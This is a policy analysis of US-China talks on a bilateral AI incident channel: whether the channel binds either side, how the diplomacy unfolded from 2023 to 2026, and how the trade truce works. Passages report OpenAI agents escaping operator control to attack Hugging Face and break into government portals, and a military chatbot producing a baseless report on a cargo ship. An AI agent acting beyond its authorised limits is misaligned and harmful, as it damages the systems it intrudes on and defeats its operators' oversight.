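# Why US-China trade talks have produced no binding channel for AI incidents, and what that means for managed competition

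## What an AI incident channel is, and what would make it binding

An AI incident channel is a standing arrangement through which one government can tell another about an AI incident and get an answer. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or unauthorised access, whether through accident, loss of control or deliberate misuse. In September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up such a channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which carries the official Chinese list of results in English, lists the channel and a new AI dialogue together as item seven.

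As of 4 December 2026, that agreement to establish a channel is still all that is public. Neither government has published operating terms. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's lead in these talks, said that the two countries were creating a direct line on which each could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of the speech text by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the line was operational.

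### Dialogue, hotline, notification agreement

Press coverage of the September deal mixed up several kinds of arrangement, each with different requirements for the governments that join. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentioned comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", and other outlets wrote of a hotline.

A regular dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings, such as the earlier US-China talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of those talks, while several Chinese ministries and regulators supported the Chinese delegation. Such meetings are useful for comparing views on the dangers, but they don't help when an incident happens two months before the next session.

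A hotline is a direct link that both sides keep ready for a crisis, but neither has promised to use it or to answer. The US and Chinese defence establishments have one, the Defense Telephone Link. A call on it takes 48 hours' advance notice to arrange, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a July 2026 preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

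A notification agreement commits each side to report defined events to the other, usually within a set time. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, and to state the planned date, launch area and impact area. These terms were specific enough for a duty officer to tell whether a notice was due and what it had to include.

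The US-China channel could turn out to be a hotline or something closer to a notification agreement. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, a news report of 21 September, Bessent called it an "incident line", which suggests a hotline, and said the two sides still wanted to start discussing protocols. In a November speech, he described each country notifying the other about its own models. That sounds more like a duty to report, though the speech itself doesn't oblige either country to do so.

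### Which incidents a government would want to report

A government's willingness to report an incident depends a good deal on who will look guilty.

Misuse by criminals is the easy case for an incident channel, because neither government did it and both could be the next victim. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Bessent also included non-state actors in his list of dangers in September. But if the criminals are running a stolen copy of an American company's model, warning Beijing also means admitting the theft.

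The main reason to report an AI accident, such as a malfunction in a system managing part of a power grid, is to keep neighbouring countries from mistaking the damage for an attack. That reason is strong only when the effects cross a border. If a failure is purely domestic, a government will mostly see embarrassment in telling a rival about it.

Loss of control over an agent is a harder case, and probably the one where a channel would be most useful. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human intervention, and its operator has lost control when it acts outside the limits set for it and the operator cannot promptly stop it. This happened in 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government pages,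 as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* recalled in November. If the portal had been Chinese, the break-in would have looked to Beijing much like American espionage, and an early message explaining what had happened could have prevented a bad decision. But Beijing would also have learned from the message what the company had built and how badly the company had contained it. Beijing would also have had to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had sent the agent deliberately would also claim that it had escaped.

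No government will report its own deliberate operations. Karson and Koh accept this and would leave clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents to other mechanisms. That scope seems right, but it assumes that somebody knows the cause. In the first hours of an intrusion, when a notice is most useful, the victim often doesn't. A channel limited to incidents of known and innocent origin could not carry a notice in those cases. Karson and Koh partly address this problem by proposing that the channel carry technical facts and exclude arguments about blame.

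Definitions of an incident also differ in how serious it must be. Karson and Koh count only discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and might also exclude a break-in by an AI agent that a company discovers and cleans up within days. A definition that includes near misses and unauthorised access would cover that break-in, but would produce many more messages. Some of that extra traffic could help, because Karson and Koh want routine, non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working.

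### What binds a state

An agreement is binding when it creates an obligation under international law, and its title matters little. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain in 1990 were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted he had never intended to make one. Lawyers look at the terms, signatures and circumstances to decide whether the governments took on legal obligations or only stated what they hoped to do.

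The United States can take on a binding international obligation through either a treaty or an executive agreement. A treaty, in the constitutional sense, needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it. An executive agreement needs no such vote. The president concludes it on his own constitutional authority, or on authority from a statute or an earlier treaty, and it is just as binding under international law. The great majority of modern US international agreements are executive agreements, including the 1988 missile launch agreement. A president who wanted a binding AI notification agreement could therefore very likely sign one without the Senate's consent.

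A political commitment ranks below both of these. It is a promise between governments that carries no legal obligation. Summit statements and fact sheets are normally political commitments.

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the executive agreements it had concluded. A 2022 amendment made the reporting monthly and extended it to non-binding instruments that could significantly affect US foreign policy, except those that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authorities. The Act gives Congress no power to approve or veto what is reported, but the executive branch would probably have to send the relevant committees any written US-China memorandum on AI incidents, even a non-binding one, provided a civilian department concluded it.

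A 1990 law sets out China's procedure for concluding treaties. Treaties and "important agreements" go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, which decides whether to ratify them. These include political treaties and any agreement whose terms differ from existing Chinese law. Other agreements need only the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, and some only have to be filed or registered after signature. A summit text can skip this procedure, but an incident agreement could plausibly take any of these routes, depending on how much it required. If it required Chinese companies to hand over information in ways that current law doesn't allow, it would have to go to the Standing Committee.

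Under international law, a state that breaches a binding agreement must stop the breach and repair the damage, and if the breach is serious, the other side may suspend its own performance. But neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a judge would be unlikely to hear the case. The injured government could retaliate, stop sending its own incident notices, and say publicly that its rival does not keep its word.

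It could also do all of that over a broken political commitment. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), a fact sheet much like the one of September 2026, listed the results of Xi's visit to Barack Obama. The visit's best-known promise was that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise gave them no legal claim to bring, so they indicted individual hackers and blamed China publicly.

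If the penalties are that similar, it is fair to ask what binding status would add. Karson and Koh don't want it. Their channel would be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments, which makes it easier to join and leaves less to dispute. The US government is wary for its own reasons. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The argument for binding status is that it could affect which messages get sent. A voluntary channel will carry notices the sender wanted to send anyway, so warnings about criminals will probably get through. With a runaway agent, the sender has something to hide, and a legal duty would at least give officials who favour disclosure an argument to use against colleagues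 who don't. It is unclear whether that argument would win in either capital.

### The two texts of September 2026

The two governments published separate texts rather than a joint document. The American text, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), appeared shortly before midnight in Washington on 25 September. The State Council published the Chinese text on its English site on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI paragraph from each, and both paragraphs are short enough to compare phrase by phrase.

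| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

The term "super intelligence" comes from President Donald Trump, who dislikes "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry's response was cooler. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", and China's own documents have continued to refer to AI. The difference is only a matter of taste as long as both terms cover the same technology, but a binding text would need to resolve it because somebody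 could argue that an "SI incident" involves only the most advanced systems.

"By November" could mean before the month begins, unlike "in November". China's commerce ministry then offered a third version, before the end of November, in a statement that Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported on 28 September. The ministry also said that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had already held a first session of the dialogue during the trade talks just before the summit, which supports the American use of the past tense, "established".

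The channel had no such backing. The two governments' wording matches here, as both agreed to establish the channel, which means it was still to be created. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), published earlier the same day, also used the future tense.

"Agreed to establish" is better read as a political commitment than as a legal obligation. Each government issued its own version of the text, the versions differ, and neither is a signed instrument. The case for a legal obligation is that treaty lawyers tend to avoid "agree" when they want a text to stay non-binding, and that two heads of state backed this one. Even if the phrase were legally binding, it would oblige the two countries only to set up a channel, not to send any messages through it.

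Both sides' texts leave out the same things. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and He, a vice premier, lead the dialogue, but neither text names an office to send or receive notices. Neither text defines what would trigger a notice. Stan observed that the American fact sheet leaves open what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz that it was unclear what notifications each side would give. The closest thing to a public threshold is in the American proposal from before the summit, which Stan describes as an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. Neither text says what a notice must contain or when it must be sent, so a notice sent after a month would be as acceptable as one sent after an hour. The lack of a confidentiality rule may turn out to be the most awkward gap, since a useful notice could describe an unrepaired software flaw or an unreleased model. Without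 such a rule, the sender has to assume that the other side's intelligence services will read the notice.

### How far the channel has got

A channel is announced when governments have said they will have one. It is staffed when offices on both sides have people on duty who know how to reach each other, and in use once those offices exchange messages, including tests. It is binding when a government that withholds a notice breaks international law. This last grade is partly independent of the others, since two governments could sign a binding agreement and never use it, or exchange messages for years without any obligation to do so.

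Public evidence shows only that the US-China channel has been announced. Veja reported on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, that the details were still to be settled in the days ahead. When Bessent came home, he presented a different AI result as one of the trip's main achievements. The two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments can staff a line without advertising it, but both leaders had promised this one at a summit, and Shenzhen would have been the natural place to announce that it was open.

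The military talks between the two countries are a reason not to expect an AI channel soon. In early November 2025, US war secretary Pete Hegseth announced after meeting his Chinese counterpart that the two armed forces would set up direct channels and work out the details in further meetings (24.hu, *Katonai forródrótot hoznak létre az USA és Kína hadseregei között*, 2025). Almost eleven months later, according to Xinhua's list of summit results, the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

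### Managed competition

Managed competition is rivalry in which both sides keep competing but agree limits and keep communicating to avoid conflict. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, did much to popularise the idea with his 2021 essay *Short of War*, which argued for "managed strategic competition" between Washington and Beijing. The Biden administration similarly talked about "guardrails", or rules to keep competition from becoming conflict, as USIP's *Three Key Takeaways from the Biden-Xi Summit* recorded. "We're always going to be rivals," Bessent said in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025), before adding that there were things the two countries could do together. Beijing objects to the word "competition". Xi told Biden in 2023 that competition between major countries could not solve the problems facing either of them,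 and his government prefers the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House has adopted that phrase too, but after the May 2026 summit Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. In Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, foreign minister Wang Yi explained part of that doctrine, saying that fairness includes rejecting zero-sum games and not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages". If the relationship is a competition with guardrails, the United States can consistently withhold advanced chips from China while running an incident channel with it, but by Wang's definition withholding the chips is unfair.

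## How the two governments came to discuss an AI channel, 2023 to 2026

The US and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI on 15 November 2023, when Joe Biden, then US president, met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, according to a history of the diplomacy that the Los Angeles Times published in May 2026. The newspaper doesn't say who formed that impression, but the witnesses it names from the early rounds all served in the Biden administration. China agreed to set up such a channel almost three years after the Woodside meeting.

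Neither government included the idea of a red phone in its official account of the Woodside meeting, and both promised only that officials would hold talks on AI. They met mainly to stop relations from getting worse. The result that drew most attention was the return of military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. AI was a lower priority, and the two sides took six months to hold the talks they had promised.

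### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation included officials from the technology ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

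The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the large US delegation arrived with high hopes and abruptly lost them. The Chinese treated the risk as an academic concern and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls, which Beijing sees as a way of holding China back.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting is more polite, but it agrees about the export controls. The ministry wrote that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI, that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, and that the Chinese side had stated its stern position on US restrictions against China in AI. The ministry did not mention brushing aside American fears, but it would be unlikely to report that. The White House said that its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

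The Chinese delegation's reasons for showing so little interest in runaway AI are harder to establish. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thinks they found the extreme risks abstract because Chinese policy concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, while American companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that explanation. He says that Chinese technologists follow American work closely and that China's lag behind the United States is not a strategic choice. Both men could be partly right, since Chinese engineers may have understood the danger while the diplomats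 in Geneva may have had instructions to talk about chips.

Washington had also left little to bargain over. American officials told reporters beforehand that US technology policy was not up for negotiation, and on the day of the talks Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that Washington wanted to discuss the dangers of AI while denying China the means to build it. The delegations issued no joint text, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

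### Lima and the change of administration

Biden and Xi agreed on one written sentence about AI. On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. The United States had asked for the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar declarations, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

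The leaders affirmed something narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which was to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also covers early warning and communications, and a government could use AI in both and still keep its word, as long as a person made the final decision to launch. Neither side offered the other any way to check. The two governments were probably able to agree because the commitment required little of them, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch on its own. Sullivan valued it mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could agree on something about AI.

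Donald Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier. Sullivan says he told the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem particularly interested because they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI. He is a Democrat describing his successors, but their public conduct supports his account. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, told an international AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

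The Geneva dialogue lapsed without an announcement. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the Lima sentence.

Beijing continued to raise AI cooperation in a limited way. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the fields with good prospects for cooperation. China was also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

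### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Washington returned to the idea of a channel because of Mythos, a model that the San Francisco AI company Anthropic unveiled in spring 2026. People across the industry and the government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of banks, hospitals and government departments. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump travelled to Beijing in May. Sullivan thought the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

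The alarm probably had different causes in the two capitals. American officials worried about what such a model could do. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had been complaining for months about a shortage of computing power. That is at least partly a fear of falling behind, and a government with that fear would want chips as well as warnings. But the evidence for Beijing's reaction is thin, since it comes from unnamed officials and one former American diplomat. It is better evidence of what Washington believed about Chinese alarm than of the alarm itself.

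Few people in Washington wanted much more than a channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. An older worry was that Beijing would plead weakness to win concessions, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Shortly before the trip, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel like those the two countries have in other sensitive fields, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

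Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and after the visit China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States, Geopolitechs reported. The dialogue roughly restored what the two governments had promised at Woodside in 2023. They agreed on an incident channel only in September, although an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had given them a real case to consider.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

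The new dialogue first met on Sunday 20 September in New York, during a round of trade talks. He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, joined by the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short Xinhua dispatch, is mostly about trade despite its headline and mentions AI only in its last sentence.

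China's commerce ministry gave slightly more detail four days later. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a ministry spokesman said the talks were the eighth round of consultations under the two countries' trade mechanism and included the first dialogue on AI under it. The round also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, puts the talks at eight hours, and with so much else on the agenda, AI can't have taken up many of them.

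At the meeting, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to Roytburg. It is less clear what He Lifeng asked for on AI. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the week, but Greer had said that the controls were not on the agenda for the talks, as Huxiu reports. If so, Beijing accepted an AI item in September without chips on the same agenda, which its delegation in Geneva had been unwilling to do. However, it had other chances to raise chips during Xi's visit.

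Chinese officials seem to have regarded the details as unfinished. People involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It says the two sides would have to settle which events to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report. It also says these points need to be binding in some way, not just agreed verbally. That is closer to a notification agreement than anything Washington has published, although a commentary account cannot commit the Chinese government to it. Another open question, according to Huxiu, is who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. Beijing does not want Washington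 alone to define this.

The same commentary, by Wang Zhiyuan, offers an explanation for the agreement based on an incident that CNN reported on 18 September. Citing four sources, CNN said that intelligence analysts at US special operations command had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship's voyage in the spring, during the US conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding team had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Wang points out that the New York talks began two days after the story appeared.

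But the timing is weak evidence of a link. American officials were already discussing a channel before the May summit, and China had announced the AI dialogue after it. The story may have made a channel easier to defend in public, or the Pentagon may have told Bessent about the near miss long before CNN reported it. Neither government has connected the near miss to the channel.

Trump's statements that week pointed the other way. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public position and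 its private diplomacy did not fully match. But the two can be reconciled. Requiring companies to test their models would have been the kind of rule Trump was rejecting, whereas an arrangement for governments to warn each other leaves companies free to build what they like. An incident channel may therefore have been one of the few AI measures he could accept without contradicting himself.

The two governments agreed to establish the channel at the end of the summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry was asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. It said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for global AI governance,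 according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing had taken the same position after the Geneva talks.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent widened the agenda before the next summit. In his 10 November speech, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve such talks. But Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

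Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Chinese government's written account of the meeting is general. According to Xinhua, as quoted by Veja, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

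The Americans made the stronger claims a day later, in spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Mint. In the same sentence, he said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would cover any military decision an AI system makes, perhaps down to the route of a supply drone, while the second would restrict only major actions. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

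Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their contents or of when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had said he needed no such guardrails. In Shenzhen he had told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may distinguish between rules agreed by two leaders and rules made by an international body. The published Chinese remarks about communication and human control don't confirm that Xi agreed to write any rules.

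For now, the military understanding rests on Bessent's description of a conversation between two other people. The Lima sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once, a question Centrum.cz raises.

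If CNN's account of the cargo ship is right, people read the chatbot's report, believed it and sent the aircraft. A rule requiring human involvement would have been satisfied at every step, including the mistaken ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, supports the presidents' understanding but told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI precisely so they can decide faster than their opponents. A useful rule would have to specify how much checking a person must do before acting, and neither government has publicly proposed one.

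### Whether the November dialogue took place

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were under way within the trade mechanism, but it named no source. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the session as set for November.

As of 4 December, there is no known public report that the session took place. If it did, its level and result are unknown.

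The silence is odd because the same trade mechanism produced news that week. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day. If officials were willing to publicise farm talks, they would probably have publicised an AI session that both leaders had promised, so a postponement looks more likely than a secret meeting. The governments may also count whatever Trump and Xi said about AI in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. The Taiwanese report says the September agreement called for another round in the fourth quarter. On that looser reading, the two sides have until the end of December, and Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*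 (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again that month at the G20 summit.

### What moved the talks and what slowed them

Perceived danger best explains why the talks resumed when they did. The Trump administration ignored the subject for more than a year, then changed its mind within weeks of Mythos. Danger explains the pace of the talks much less well. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, yet the AI dialogue did not meet until the trade negotiators gathered in September. American alarm had also achieved very little in 2024, because the Chinese delegation didn't share it.

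The change of government in Washington explains the silence of 2025, but it explains less than Sullivan's account suggests. When Biden left office, the Geneva dialogue had already gone eight months without a second round, and the people who had started it were in charge throughout. A future handover could do real damage to the Shenzhen understanding, because the next administration would have to rely on Bessent's television interview for what was said there, whereas it can look up what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima.

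The choice of ministry has probably mattered more than either government admits. In Geneva, the National Security Council and the State Department met the Chinese foreign ministry for separate talks that needed their own justification, and a second meeting was never scheduled. Bessent and He already meet regularly about trade, so they could add AI to an existing agenda, and both have direct access to their presidents. This may be why the dialogue exists at all. But AI gets only the time left over from trade, as the Chinese negotiators' remark about September suggests. Others would also have to carry out what the two men agree, since neither runs an office that investigates AI incidents or commands any troops, although it was Bessent who announced the rule about military decisions.

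His other duties complicate matters further, because he is asking China to warn the United States about AI incidents while running the Treasury, which helped write the newest limits on China's AI industry. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written, according to Mint. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry included the remote access rules in a long list of American measures that it said went against the two presidents' consensus, United Daily News reported. The same ministry had announced the first AI dialogue in September.

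## How the trade truce works, and why it has carried no AI security commitment

Trade officials run the US-China AI dialogue, and the trade truce is the largest agreement they have reached together. Trump and Xi agreed on it in Busan on 30 October 2025, after their negotiators worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists fourteen promises, ten Chinese and four American, on subjects from soybeans to port fees, but none on AI.

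### What each side put on hold

In spring 2025 the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other above 100%, then backed down. Each kept an extra 34% tariff on the other's goods but suspended 24 points of it, leaving 10% in force.

That autumn the dispute spread beyond tariffs. American firms already needed a licence to export to companies on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. At the end of September the department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended that requirement to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). On 9 October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and weapons. Five days later the United States began charging fees on China-linked ships entering its ports, and China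 charged American ships in return, according to Vedder Price's *Port Entry Fees on Pause*.

The truce suspended these measures for about a year, and in November 2026 the two governments extended most of the suspensions by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026) covers many of the orders.

| Measure on hold | Who suspended it | By what order | Until |
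|---|---|---|---|
| 24-point tariff on Chinese goods | United States | presidential executive order | no longer applies: the Supreme Court struck down the tariff in February 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Commerce Department rule | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on China-linked ships | United States | notice from the US Trade Representative | 9 January 2027 |
| 24-point tariff on US goods | China | notice from the cabinet's tariff commission | 10 January 2027 |
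| Port fees on US-linked ships | China | transport ministry notice | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | commerce ministry notice | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China | commerce ministry notice | 27 January 2027 |

Some promises went beyond suspensions. China agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028 and to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, to North America. In return, Trump took 10 percentage points off a separate tariff he had imposed over fentanyl.

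The two sides have published no joint text of the truce, and even the American documents give different end dates for China's exemptions from its own tariffs on some US imports. In the White House list, the exemptions would last until 31 December 2026. The executive order that Trump signed a few days later, published in the Federal Register as *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates Consistent With the Economic and Trade Arrangement* (2025), gives 10 November 2026.

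Bessent announced the extension on 23 September after meeting He Lifeng, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Each agency still had to issue a new order before the old one expired on 10 November, because the announcement itself changed no rules. As late as 28 October, Dechert had found no order extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and without one the rule would have come back into force automatically. The Commerce Department acted on 5 November, the US Trade Representative on 6 November, and China's tariff commission and transport ministry on 9 November.

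### The Board of Trade and the 30 billion dollars

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments also agreed to create a Board of Trade, to manage trade in goods that neither considers sensitive, and a Board of Investment, where officials can discuss investment disputes. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they announced at the September summit that both boards were operating.

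The Board of Trade's first task is a swap of tariff cuts. Each side would lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other, a plan some participants call "30 for 30", according to the law firm Skadden (2026). China's commerce ministry said in May that the cuts should cover products "of equivalent scale", according to The Standard's *China to work with US on slashing tariffs* (2026). Fakti.bg's *US and China discuss tariffs ahead of Trump–Xi meeting* (2026) lists farm products, medical devices and coal among the American goods, and toys, household appliances and holiday gifts among the Chinese goods. About 90% of the products would return to the most-favoured-nation rate, the ordinary tariff a country charges most trading partners.

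As of early December, the cuts have not begun. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and announced no agreement. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen six days later didn't produce a starting date either, and progress on investment has been slow, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Each side is waiting for the other. Washington says China promised in May to buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year, in addition to the soybeans. Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson Huang Ling said on 5 November that China would expand its purchases "only on the condition" that both sides carry out the tariff cuts, Financial Express' *China, US discuss $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts* reports. Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans are heading for a seven-year low, according to a Reuters analysis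 in The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026).

### How a concession is made and withdrawn

The truce is a set of exchanges in which each government makes a specific concession by an order under its own law and can reverse it the same way. In one exchange, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earths, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Commerce Department left the rule's text in place and can reinstate the rule without further notice.

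Trump's executive order says that if China fails to carry out its commitments, he "may modify this order as necessary". His order on the fentanyl tariff has a similar clause, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Neither order requires him to prove a breach to anyone, and no court or panel would hear China's objections. China's tariff commission keeps the same freedom. When it extended its suspension in November, it said it would watch American tariff plans and adjust its countermeasures "as appropriate", according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspensions of 24% tariff on US goods* (2026).

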